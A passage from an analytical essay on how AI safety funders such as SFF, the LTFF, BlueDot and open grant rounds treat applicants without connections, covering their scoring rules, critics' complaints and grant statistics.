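Asking for a lot helped partly because of how the software worked. Recommenders set the value of an applicant's first dollar and the sum beyond which more money would be useless, and by default the value of each further dollar fell in a straight line to zero at that sum. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar at 10 for two applicants and stops paying when a further dollar is worth less than 5. An organisation that could use $1 million gets $500,000, while a theorist who needs a $100,000 salary gets $50,000. Recommenders could change the line to a curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they didn't curve it nearly enough. He regretted giving too little to the Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians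 who had asked only for a reasonable amount. SFF was already planning to let recommenders enter any decreasing curve.

SFF's recommenders began by asking which cause an application belonged to and whether they cared about that cause. A plan to write papers on AI policy passed this test easily, although Mowshowitz doubted that many such papers achieved anything. They took small, concrete successes as proof of competence, while people who had spent the same years on long shots had nothing to show. This resembles Karnofsky's complaint about scoring systems, but the recommenders had no rubric to satisfy, so funders who rely on impressions of people can evidently come to favour conventional work too.

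Mowshowitz gave three reasons why knowing insiders helped applicants. First, insiders tell applicants that the round exists and what improves their odds. Second, recommenders short of time can rely on what they, or people they trust, already know about an applicant. Third, recommenders gave the benefit of the doubt to groups that seemed familiar with the community's unwritten rules. The second reason matches the model of unequal information. The third is closer to favouritism, and it could count against even an insider whose agenda implies that the community is mistaken.

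Two applications from that round show the difference. Ought was building AI tools that break research questions into small tasks. Mowshowitz at first thought this work was harmful, and much of his colleagues' enthusiasm seemed to him to come from knowing the people involved. ALLFED, which he considered an outsider, works on feeding people after a nuclear war. Recommenders questioned its competence, its ability to grow and its honesty, because it had averaged experts' estimates of the yearly risk of war without lowering the result as peaceful years went by. Mowshowitz agreed that this was an error, but suspected that better-connected organisations made similar errors without anyone demanding corrections.

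Mowshowitz admitted that his reading of his colleagues' motives was somewhat uncharitable. They funded ALLFED anyway, after tougher questioning than he thought an insider would have faced. ALLFED's head, David Denkenberger, later spent several hours on the phone with him and corrected the estimate. Neither organisation was proposing a new theory of alignment, so the comparison is better evidence about outsiders in general than about unconventional alignment research.

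In the 2021 round, SFF had more money than the recommenders knew how to spend, which should have favoured strange projects. Any one recommender, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. An applicant therefore needed only one recommender who thought a grant was better than saving the money. Recommenders were also free to fund projects that others thought harmful, but in practice colleagues' objections still counted, and several organisations lost their early supporters after a discussion of possible harms.

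### Mowshowitz since 2021

By the time Mowshowitz served again, in 2024 and 2025, good applicants were plentiful and money was short. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), he wrote that he had worked well beyond the required hours in both rounds but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, and he concluded that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable."

Those heuristics led him to recommend some unconventional theoretical work to donors. He had "high confidence" in CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's group, although he had decided he couldn't spare the time to study its mathematics. He also listed, with low confidence, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which plans to spend eight years or more looking for a mathematical basis for ethics, drawing partly on Eastern philosophy. He had seen plenty of signs that the project was "rather bonkers", but several people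 he trusted had strongly endorsed it. Its leader, Alex Zhu, is apparently the same person who recommended the three theorists to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019.

Defenders of reputation-based funding could cite this as a clear example in their favour. A reviewer who had only the written plan would probably have judged it "bonkers" and gone no further, but people vouched for it and persuaded Mowshowitz to bring it to donors' attention. Critics could cite the same example, because a stranger with an equally odd plan would have had nobody to vouch for it. Mowshowitz's trust also depends on his sources staying enthusiastic. He still backed Orthogonal, another small theory group, but noted that his sources had become less keen on it.

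*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* also makes a case for giving individuals money without conditions. Mowshowitz argues that people who must keep justifying themselves to funders shift their work towards whatever funders can easily judge, and he thinks this has badly damaged academic science. Anonymous donors pay him to write about whatever he thinks best, so he knows the arrangement first-hand and has an obvious reason to favour it.

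He advises donors to look for people whose merits they can see and large funders can't. If a donor knows that others passed over a project only because they hadn't heard of it, the project is good value. This could help outsiders to the established funds, but only those who know somebody with money. He wrote that he did not know whether the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) favoured insiders, and he doubted that the fund's managers knew either.

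A newer recommender, whom a fellow recommender calls Zach, was harsher about SFF in *SFF is very suboptimal*. He served in the 2026 round and thinks he read none of the roughly 200 applications in full. Recommenders often relied on AI-written summaries. Most had never done the job before, nobody was responsible for following an applicant from year to year, and recommenders did not by default see what professional grantmakers knew about an organisation. He thought the long application form deterred promising applicants. His fellow recommender endorsed the whole critique.

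Ethan Ashkie's company, which runs the process, replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and had divided the work among themselves. It argued that a shorter form would attract careless applications that would take attention away from careful ones. Zach thought that SFF's grants probably achieved more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same money. His evidence is about haste and poor tools, not favouritism. But a recommender who reads only a summary of a stranger's proposal learns even less about the applicant than the full form could convey. Summaries probably also convey standard experiments better than new arguments.

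One reader who was used to National Institutes of Health applications, which can run to over 100 pages, found SFF's form easy by comparison. An academic outsider may therefore mind the form less than an independent researcher who has never applied for a grant.

### Inside the Long-Term Future Fund

Asya Bergal joined the LTFF in 2020, chaired it from February 2021, and published her reflections when she stepped down in 2023. She also worked at Open Philanthropy. She thought the fund had done a lot of good and named its support for Kosoy among its best grants, but she took much of the blame for letting the fund become slow and unreliable while applications quadrupled.

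Bergal said the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Managers typically worked three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee. By default, one manager assessed an application and Bergal gave it a second look.

This probably favoured familiar names, for the same reason as in SFF's hurried rounds, though Bergal did not say so. A manager working mostly alone also has fewer colleagues to point out when a familiar applicant's plan is weak.

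Unconventional insiders may have benefited when only one fund manager scored their application. According to the LTFF's description of its scoring, the manager in charge of an application rated it from −5 to +5, other managers could add scores, and the average had to exceed a threshold that rose over time from about 2 to 2.9. If the manager in charge gave a strange project 5 and a colleague gave it 0, the average of 2.5 would have passed at first but failed later. If no colleague had time to score it, the average stayed at 5, so one manager's support could be enough, as long as Bergal agreed and had assigned the application to someone who liked it.

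*A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* presents the fund's purpose as supporting "weirder" projects in a field where other funders often want long track records or fear bad publicity. The document is an appeal for donations, so it stresses what donors would lose without the fund. Bergal had also made the claim harder to check by ending the requirement to publish detailed explanations and letting some grantees stay off the public record. She thought the managers' time was better used making more good grants than educating the public, and that some people would not have applied if publication had been compulsory.

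A former manager raised a more serious worry in reply to Bergal. This person had left the LTFF because of work on the board of Effective Ventures, the fund's parent charity, after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had financed much AI safety work. The manager decided not to return, partly because they were sceptical of a system that "moved money primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". They said that managers had a fair amount of power but little time, training or support, and that the fund had recruited them from too narrow a group.

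This testimony is valuable because the former manager saw the decisions from inside and gained nothing obvious by criticising former colleagues. It describes where the money went, but doesn't show whether better applicants elsewhere missed out. The former manager suggested hiring people with more time and less expertise, but acknowledged never having done the hiring. Such staff would help outsiders with conventional plans, because they could check references and ask specialists about the proposed experiments. These staff might do less for a new theory of agency, because a manager who can't follow the argument has to defer to the theorist's friends or critics.

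### Critics and the replies they received

In 2023 a critic of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, complained that the technical alignment organisations with substantial funding were all in the San Francisco Bay Area. The critic concluded that close ties to the funder's staff greatly improved an applicant's chances and seemed almost necessary. One reader replied that the critic had listed only some of the grantees, and that one of those listed, the Alignment Research Center, had received just $265,000.

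Another reader attributed the pattern to migration. People who care about AI safety move to Berkeley because others already have, and there they share offices, parties and sometimes partners with grantmakers. On this account, moving to Berkeley may lead a researcher to both a grant and a friendship with a grantmaker, and the friendship need not have caused the grant. Even so, an alignment researcher in Warsaw who may do equally good work is still at a disadvantage, with no chance of meeting a funder at a party. The same reader doubted that the critic's remedy, a larger pool of independent regrantors, would help, because the funder would probably choose them from the people it already supported.

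A specialist in airborne disease made a similar complaint about pandemic grants. The specialist was stunned by how few experts effective altruists consulted, and thought effective altruists preferred "value-aligned" people, which could lead to funding friends and friends of friends. An LTFF manager asked for examples of grants the fund should not have made, or should have made instead. The specialist would discuss particular grants only in private, so the manager sent a private message.

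As a result, outsiders can't judge whether the specialist was right. The specialist also said in the complaint that they did not feel able to assess the AI grants. Medicine has recognised experts whom funders can prefer, whereas alignment researchers disagree about who the experts are. A funder who prefers a "value-aligned" theorist to a machine-learning professor may be ignoring expertise or protecting the kind of agenda that the professor would reject.

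Funders sometimes reply that they turn down fewer good projects than critics suppose. In another discussion in 2023, Claire Zabel, then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, said a substantial fraction of the rejected applications she saw seemed likely to do harm. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, asked for examples of good AI safety projects that had failed to get money in the previous year. Kat Woods, who was setting up a rival funding network, answered that many projects got only part of what they needed, and that investors get far better feedback than grantmakers but still miss good companies. Other participants thought established funders used warnings about harm to keep control of decisions.

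Parikh's request was reasonable but hard to meet, because strangers who gave up after a rejection have no research to show for it.

### Accounts from rejected applicants

The most detailed complaint by a rejected applicant came in 2025 from the director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had just run out of money. He counted four people with academic-style research backgrounds for every political advocate on AI safety funders' grantmaking teams. He argued that people with research backgrounds feel more comfortable judging research, and that their warm relations with researchers may subtly bias their decisions. He found nobody on the AI safety teams at five large funders who had made grants outside effective altruism.

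He published the rejections he had received. Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes" and did not explain how it had judged them. The LTFF sent a standard letter. One SFF recommender admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me", so the decision depended at least partly on what unnamed people in Washington thought of the group.

A manager of the LTFF had worked at the director's organisation, so the director was not an outsider in the usual sense. This connection didn't secure funding for the organisation and may have hurt its chances, since that manager thought political advocacy was unpromising. An insider can therefore lose out when grantmakers dislike a whole approach. This case involved lobbying rather than alignment research, but funders could also reject a theorist whose agenda conflicts with their shared assumptions.

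The director wanted to remedy this with written criteria and points for each. He had spent five years running competitions for homeless services, in which a housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. One LTFF manager told him that no functional fund had formal criteria, and that the LTFF deliberately employed people with different principles. The director replied with published scoring rubrics from other foundations. Another grantmaker feared that applicants would do useless things just to earn points, such as arranging hundreds of meetings with congressional staff.

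Published criteria would help strangers with conventional plans, who could see in advance what a funder wanted. They would do much less for the forum writer who plans to think for a year, because it is hard to say what should earn that writer points. The director would have let grantmakers override the scores if they explained why in writing. That exception could get an unconventional project funded, but grantmakers would presumably use it most often for people they already trusted.

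Other applicants had trouble learning why funders turned them down. Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, said it had missed the chance to answer Open Philanthropy's doubts about its work. A senior director at the Brookings Institution with more than 15 years in public advocacy told the Center for AI Policy's director that Open Philanthropy had rejected his proposed communications project after several weeks of negotiation, without a detailed explanation. His credentials from outside the field evidently did not guarantee him a grant, but we cannot judge whether he deserved one without seeing the proposal.

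All three were organisations or established professionals. Unknown theorists seem to publish such accounts much less often, perhaps because they have no donors or staff to explain themselves to. Few people describe getting funded without connections, either. In 2021 Mowshowitz did bring one group of people who were not effective-altruist insiders to SFF's attention: Emergent Ventures India, which funds talented people in India. But he did so because he admired the economist Tyler Cowen's skill at picking people, so he knew the group's reputation before it applied.

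### Who speaks and who stays silent

Even people who no longer need a fund's approval find it awkward to criticise it in public. Three of the 2021 recommenders revealed their names, and the rest stayed anonymous. When one recommender published *SFF is very suboptimal*, a reader suggested that a private note might have been better, given the damage to SFF's reputation. A fellow recommender was holding back the point that worried them most, because SFF had suggested waiting until it settled its policy in September. Bergal added a section on the LTFF's successes after readers of her draft thought it made her view of the fund sound negative overall.

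Grantees have more to lose by speaking openly. A researcher who thinks a funder chose them out of friendship has no reason to say so, and one who was funded despite having no friends there may not know why. Public praise is also selective. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz left out groups he thought a poor use of donations, without naming them, and offered to remove any organisation that asked, so readers can't tell from the list which unconventional projects he considered and rejected.

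Mowshowitz, Bergal and the 2026 recommender are insiders with different interests, but all three describe having too few hours for too many applications, and none of them gains by admitting it. Mowshowitz says that recommenders relied on their existing impressions of people and organisations instead. The testimony is much weaker on whether the field lost good research as a result, because the grantmakers never investigated the applicants they overlooked and the applicants never saw the grantmakers' discussions. A funder could learn more by fully assessing a random sample of rejected applicants its evaluators didn't know, with interviews and references, and counting how often the evaluators changed their minds.

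## Routes for applicants without connections

Several funders have invited applications from people they know nothing about, and the results are a rough test of how much open applications help. Ideally, each funder would record who applied, who judged the applications, how many applicants they didn't know won grants, and how unusual those applicants' ideas were. Most publish only the number of applications and grants, and some leave out the number of applications.

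### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) ran three rounds, received 211 applications and made 34 grants totalling about $1.3 million. It then switched to rolling applications, which for a time made it the only funder in the field that would consider almost any proposal from anyone at any date. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants totalling about $9.1 million. The share of applications it funded rose from 16 to 30 per cent.

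The fund did not publish separate figures for insiders and strangers, so a stranger's chances may still have been much lower than 30 per cent. If a third of the 878 applicants were insiders and 80 per cent of them won grants, only 5 per cent of the strangers did. With the same share of insiders but a 40 per cent success rate among them, 25 per cent of the strangers would have won grants.

By 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was making only about 20 grants a year, and in August 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead gives several reasons, including that other funders now run large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes, and that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

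A third reason was that many of the grants that most excited the lead were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses the fund, because they went to individuals or companies, or paid for work close to policy. These grants took disproportionate time, and some risked the charity's reputation. The lead began "shaping what I was willing to consider" around what the charity could easily handle.

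This obstacle hurts independent researchers most, regardless of the quality of their ideas, because they have no employer to receive the money. An insider can often find an organisation to act as fiscal sponsor, as John Wentworth did. The charity is apparently working on better procedures, which might help unknown individuals more than changing how grantmakers judge them.

The outgoing lead also defends the fund's reliance on part-time managers. The lead argues that grantmakers rarely understand any area deeply without years of experience in it, so they find it hard to build conviction in overlooked or "low status" ideas. The LTFF therefore preferred managers who spent most of their time on research or running organisations. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is building a full-time team. If the lead is right, that team may be worse at recognising good ideas that few people respect.

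EA Funds, which runs the new fund, promises to accept applications at any time from individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects. Grants will typically be below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000. EA Funds argues that many early-stage funders first decide what should exist and then look for someone to build it, so they miss projects that nobody thought to request. It expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to such projects.

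When Coefficient Giving ran an open call for projects that help people into high-impact careers, staff thought there was a 25 per cent chance of more than 40 applications. They received almost 500. They had expected the fundable ones to look like programmes from effective altruism, but many of the strongest came from well outside that network, including several from groups they hadn't known about. The result may not carry over to alignment research, because a careers programme is easier to judge than a theory of agency. Still, it is good evidence that a funder that usually finds its own grantees can badly underestimate how much good work is going on elsewhere.

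The Transformative AI Fund began with about $0.9 million from the LTFF. At the LTFF's average grant of about $35,000 in the year to March 2023, that would pay for about 26 grants, a tenth of the number the LTFF made that year. The new fund is trying to raise much more. Its case to donors focuses mostly on founders and on new organisations that could use a large expected increase in funding, so someone who wants to spend a year working alone on a theory may apply but is not the main target. The fund plans to publish quarterly reports explaining a selection of its grants, starting before the end of 2026.

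Most of the LTFF's other money, about $2.8 million, goes to people who had already applied, mainly through Lightcone Commons. The managers forwarded almost every application that the applicant had agreed to share. A reader of the closure announcement predicted that many recipients would still be friends and former colleagues of the people deciding, and thought this was inevitable in such a small field.

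### BlueDot's courses as a way in

BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now makes far more grants than the LTFF ever did. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million in total, according to Manifund. Its Rapid Grants go up to $20,000. The application form takes about 15 minutes to complete, and applicants hear back in about five days. Its Career Transition Grants go up to $200,000, and decisions take 12 days on average.

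At first, BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects* required applicants to be current participants or facilitators on one of its courses. The first 77 grants totalled just over $50,000 and went mostly to participants and facilitators, according to its *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. Most paid a few hundred dollars for computing to test models, train small ones or repeat published safety research. BlueDot also invited some people to apply for funding for work they were already doing.

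BlueDot Impact no longer requires grant applicants to have taken a course, but having taken one still helps. In *Rapid Grants*, BlueDot tells applicants they are "more likely to receive a grant" if they have taken or facilitated a course, or are active in the AI safety or biosecurity community. BlueDot made about four grants a day in the first ten months of 2026, and at that speed a familiar name or a completed course probably influences decisions a good deal.

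The courses therefore create a new set of insiders. That may be an improvement, because joining a course is much quicker than posting on a forum for three years, and a facilitator can see how a participant reasons. In the model of unequal information, the course makes the funder's estimate more reliable for people who had no other way to become known. But an introductory course presumably teaches the problems as the field already understands them, so its graduates are likely to propose projects the field will recognise. BlueDot says that it welcomes "wildcards" and that a grant can pay for living costs while someone explores a direction. Without an acceptance rate, or a count of how many grantees took a course, it's hard to tell how often an unknown applicant with an unconventional idea succeeds.

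People with a record in another field have a better chance with BlueDot Impact than with most alignment funders. According to its *Career Transition Grants*, earlier safety work is the most useful evidence, but strong work of a similar kind in another field also counts, and people with no work sample may propose other evidence. A physicist who has never written about alignment could apply on that basis. People in India or China can't apply, because those are among the 23 countries and territories to which BlueDot does not send money. Together, the 23 hold more than a third of the world's population.

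A typical Rapid Grant won't pay a salary. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* also lists 19 Seed Grants for new projects and organisations, worth $1.5 million in total, or about $79,000 each. Their recipients can get introductions to larger funders, including Coefficient Giving. So someone without connections could start with a Rapid Grant of a few thousand dollars, do impressive work, win a larger grant and then have BlueDot vouch for them. Like other exploratory funding, this route is better suited to people whose first results are easy to check than to theorists.

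### Open competitions

In July 2026, a new initiative called grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million from a single donor, Anton Makiievskyi, in one round. The rules, in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, let individuals apply without an organisation's backing. Grants ran from $5,000 to $50,000, and recipients had to publish brief quarterly updates, which would also help them become known. The three reviewers were Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the research firm Arb Research; Ryan Kidd, who heads the MATS training programme; and the trader Marcus Abramovitch.

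The round drew 581 applications. The organisers screened out 143 and the reviewers endorsed 91, but only 33 projects received funding, averaging about $30,000 each. Funding all 91 at that average would have cost about $2.8 million. A shortage of money therefore stopped more of the endorsed projects than doubts about their quality did, and such shortages tend to hurt applicants without connections more than insiders.

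Leech asked for "weird maybe-cool ideas", which is a rare invitation. But according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, the round covered exploratory work only if the applicant's earlier accomplishments justified it. An unknown applicant could therefore propose a strange project with a definite plan, but could not get funding for time to explore. The organisers considered preventing reviewers from seeing one another's scores but decided against it for that round, although experiments on evaluators suggest that visible criticism pulls scores down. They published a retrospective in August with "many ideas for the future", but had announced no second round by November.

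The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a similar competition for projects in every field. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants. The organisers tell unsuccessful applicants that many had great ideas, and that they sometimes rejected these because they could not study them deeply enough to feel comfortable. They rejected others because of complicated conflicts of interest or a lack of money. The model of unequal information predicts the first reason, which funders rarely admit so plainly.

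The Corrigibility Research Fund focuses on how to build AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. Max Harms manages it for Lightcone Infrastructure. Its first round, run by email, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants.

| Programme | Applications | Grants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% |
| LTFF, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
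| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6% |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 6% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | More than 100 | 8 | Under 8% |
| Alignment Project, first round | More than 800 | 60 | At most 7.5% |

The competitions were all much harder to win than an LTFF grant in 2022, but their judges may have been no less open to strangers. A widely advertised competition with a fixed prize fund attracts more hopeless applications, and the LTFF had an unusual amount of money to give away in the year to March 2023. An applicant would still probably fail at any one competition. A stranger with an independent 6 per cent chance in each of five competitions would have a 27 per cent chance of winning at least once.

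The Corrigibility Research Fund also awards retroactive prizes for finished work. It had paid out $75,000 by the end of September 2026 and hoped to add more than $60,000 in December. Retroactive prizes remove much of the disadvantage of being unknown to the judges, who can read the result instead of guessing whether the person will produce one. They may also give unconventional ideas a better chance, since journals that review finished papers seem less hostile to novelty than panels that review proposals.

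Someone has to fund the work before it can win a prize. A researcher who gives up six months' salary for a one-in-five chance of a $20,000 prize would win $4,000 on average, so prizes mainly suit people who have savings, have a tolerant employer or do research as a hobby. Prizes could help applicants without connections more if other funders treated winning one as a reason to offer a salary.

### Many independent judges

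Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million. Between April 2025 and June 2026 they made 146 grants worth about $2 million, and more than half of the money went to eight projects. Forethought, a research group that studies how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI, received the most, with $365,000 from five regrantors. One of them, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, gave $200,000 and wrote that he had asked Forethought to apply. Lightcone Infrastructure, which like Forethought did not need an open platform to be noticed, received $135,000 from four regrantors.

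Some of the money did go to unconventional research. Three regrantors gave $80,000 to a project on acausal interactions, in which agents that cannot communicate adjust to one another by reasoning about what the others would do. Many alignment researchers would find this a strange thing to fund. Thomas Larsen, who gave half of the money, had asked several people he trusted and received "universally positive references". He also gave $40,000 to a project that aims to build standalone models of the world, which no other regrantor funded. Larsen championed both projects, but he relied heavily on other people vouching for the first, and a stranger with the same idea might have had no referees he trusted.

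Regrantors seem more willing to fund people they don't know when the grant is small. Kidd made about a quarter of the 146 grants, nearly all of $10,000 or less. Several paid for a trip to a conference, including $900 for a student to present interpretability work. A trip like that can give an outsider connections in the field, which may be worth more to the student than the money.

Lightcone Commons had confirmed fifteen evaluators by November 2026, but they may be less independent than one would expect from a group that size, because nine of them also have roles with other funders. Five are publicly named Speculators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (Mowshowitz, Habryka, Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen), and four others have roles at the LTFF, the Transformative AI Fund, Manifund and Astral Codex Ten. Lightcone Commons also gives some "direct grantors" a budget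 for making immediate grants. When the next round allocates money to a project they have funded, the first of that money replenishes their budget.

Lightcone Commons had not published the results of its first round by 1 November. They could be more informative than most grant lists, because other funders' reviewers have judged some of the same applications. If Lightcone Commons recorded which applicants its evaluators already knew, it could check whether strangers did worse than insiders with equally strong endorsements from another funder's reviewers.

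### The Speculators' incentives

Each of the roughly 40 Speculators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can approve a grant alone, typically from a budget of about $400,000. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) names 18 of them and gives email addresses for six, so an applicant without connections can email those six.

The arrangement looks ideal for unusual applicants, since 39 people can dislike a proposal without stopping it. But a Speculator's future budget depends on what the recommenders in the next round think of the grant. SFF explains the rule with an imaginary Speculator called Alice:

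1. Alice has $200,000 and gives $50,000 to the Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000.
2. In the next round, recommenders say how much that $50,000 was worth, compared with the best dollar anyone granted in the round. If Alice is a recommender herself, SFF ignores her own opinion. Suppose the answer is $33,000.
3. SFF multiplies the answer by a factor that depends on how much Tallinn wants to spend on rewarding Speculators. With a factor of 3, Alice gets back 3 × $33,000, or $99,000.
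4. Her new budget is $150,000 + $99,000, or $249,000.

If the recommenders had considered the grant worthless, Alice would have stayed at $150,000. With a factor of 3, she could make one grant they like and one they think worthless, and end up with $199,000, almost what she started with. With a factor of 1.5, the grant they like would return only $49,500, and each grant they think worthless would permanently shrink her budget. The lower the factor, the less room Speculators have for long shots and the more pressure they face to fund whatever they expect the recommenders to want.

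Under this rule, a Speculator gains as much from finding an excellent unknown applicant as from backing a famous organisation. But the rule penalises projects that the recommenders will dislike, so it should help outsiders with conventional agendas more than anyone with a heterodox one. SFF reminds Speculators that they are free to fund things the next round is unlikely to value. It also warns applicants that a bad evaluation can hurt their reputation and the Speculator's, which gives both sides another reason for caution.

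Having 40 judges helps an applicant only if the judges think differently from one another and enough of them read the application. The named Speculators include academics as well as people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and LessWrong, so they probably don't all overlook the same things.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund states that "over 95%" of applications evaluated in past rounds received a Speculation Grant. This figure covers only applications that recommenders evaluated, and applications normally reach that stage by receiving a Speculation Grant, so it does not show what share of all applicants receive one. For example, if 1,000 people applied, Speculators approved 192 of them, and recommenders added another 8 on their own initiative, 96 per cent of evaluated applications would have a Speculation Grant, but only 19 per cent of all applicants would.

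Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, but they don't have to review the others. Most applicants without connections therefore depend on the Speculators, who have no fixed deadline for answering and don't have to give a reason.

### What project review offers strangers

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the natural comparison because it judged written proposals. Its first round drew applications from 466 institutions, fewer than two from each on average, so most applicants can't have come from the few places where alignment grantmakers have friends. Project review evidently reached many outsiders, but the overall success rate was about the same as in the open competitions, where a few well-connected individuals made the decisions.

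Most of those outsiders had an institution behind them, which an independent theorist may not have. The totals also don't show how theoretical proposals fared against experimental ones. The institute had invited work from computational complexity, game theory and learning theory as well as ordinary machine learning, so it did not rule theory out. But someone with a homemade theory of agency would be a much harder test of whether panels reject unconventional work, because they can't appeal to shared standards as a complexity theorist can.

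Another British state body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), does pay for very abstract research. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists experts in category theory and formal verification among the teams in its Safeguarded AI programme. Category theory, a highly general branch of mathematics, was part of David Girardo's background when the LTFF funded him in 2019. On this evidence, defenders of reputation-based funding go too far if they claim public money never reaches such work.

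The programme is weaker evidence about panels, though. The agency lets individual programme directors shape its programmes, and David Dalrymple, who designed this one, is also among the Speculators whom SFF names. An insider with unusual views persuaded a public agency to ask for this kind of mathematics, and researchers could then compete to supply it. This arrangement is more promising than most for applicants without connections, because the insider chooses a question rather than a friend to fund, but it still leaves out anyone whose question no such insider has thought of.

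A few funders also try to reach those people. ILIAD, which supports foundational alignment research, has a rolling open call that explicitly includes individuals outside conventional academic careers. Judging by its stated terms, it comes closest to a route for outsiders with unconventional theories. However, it publishes no grant sizes or deadlines, so a theorist with no contacts there would have to apply without knowing whether even the largest grant would cover a year's salary.
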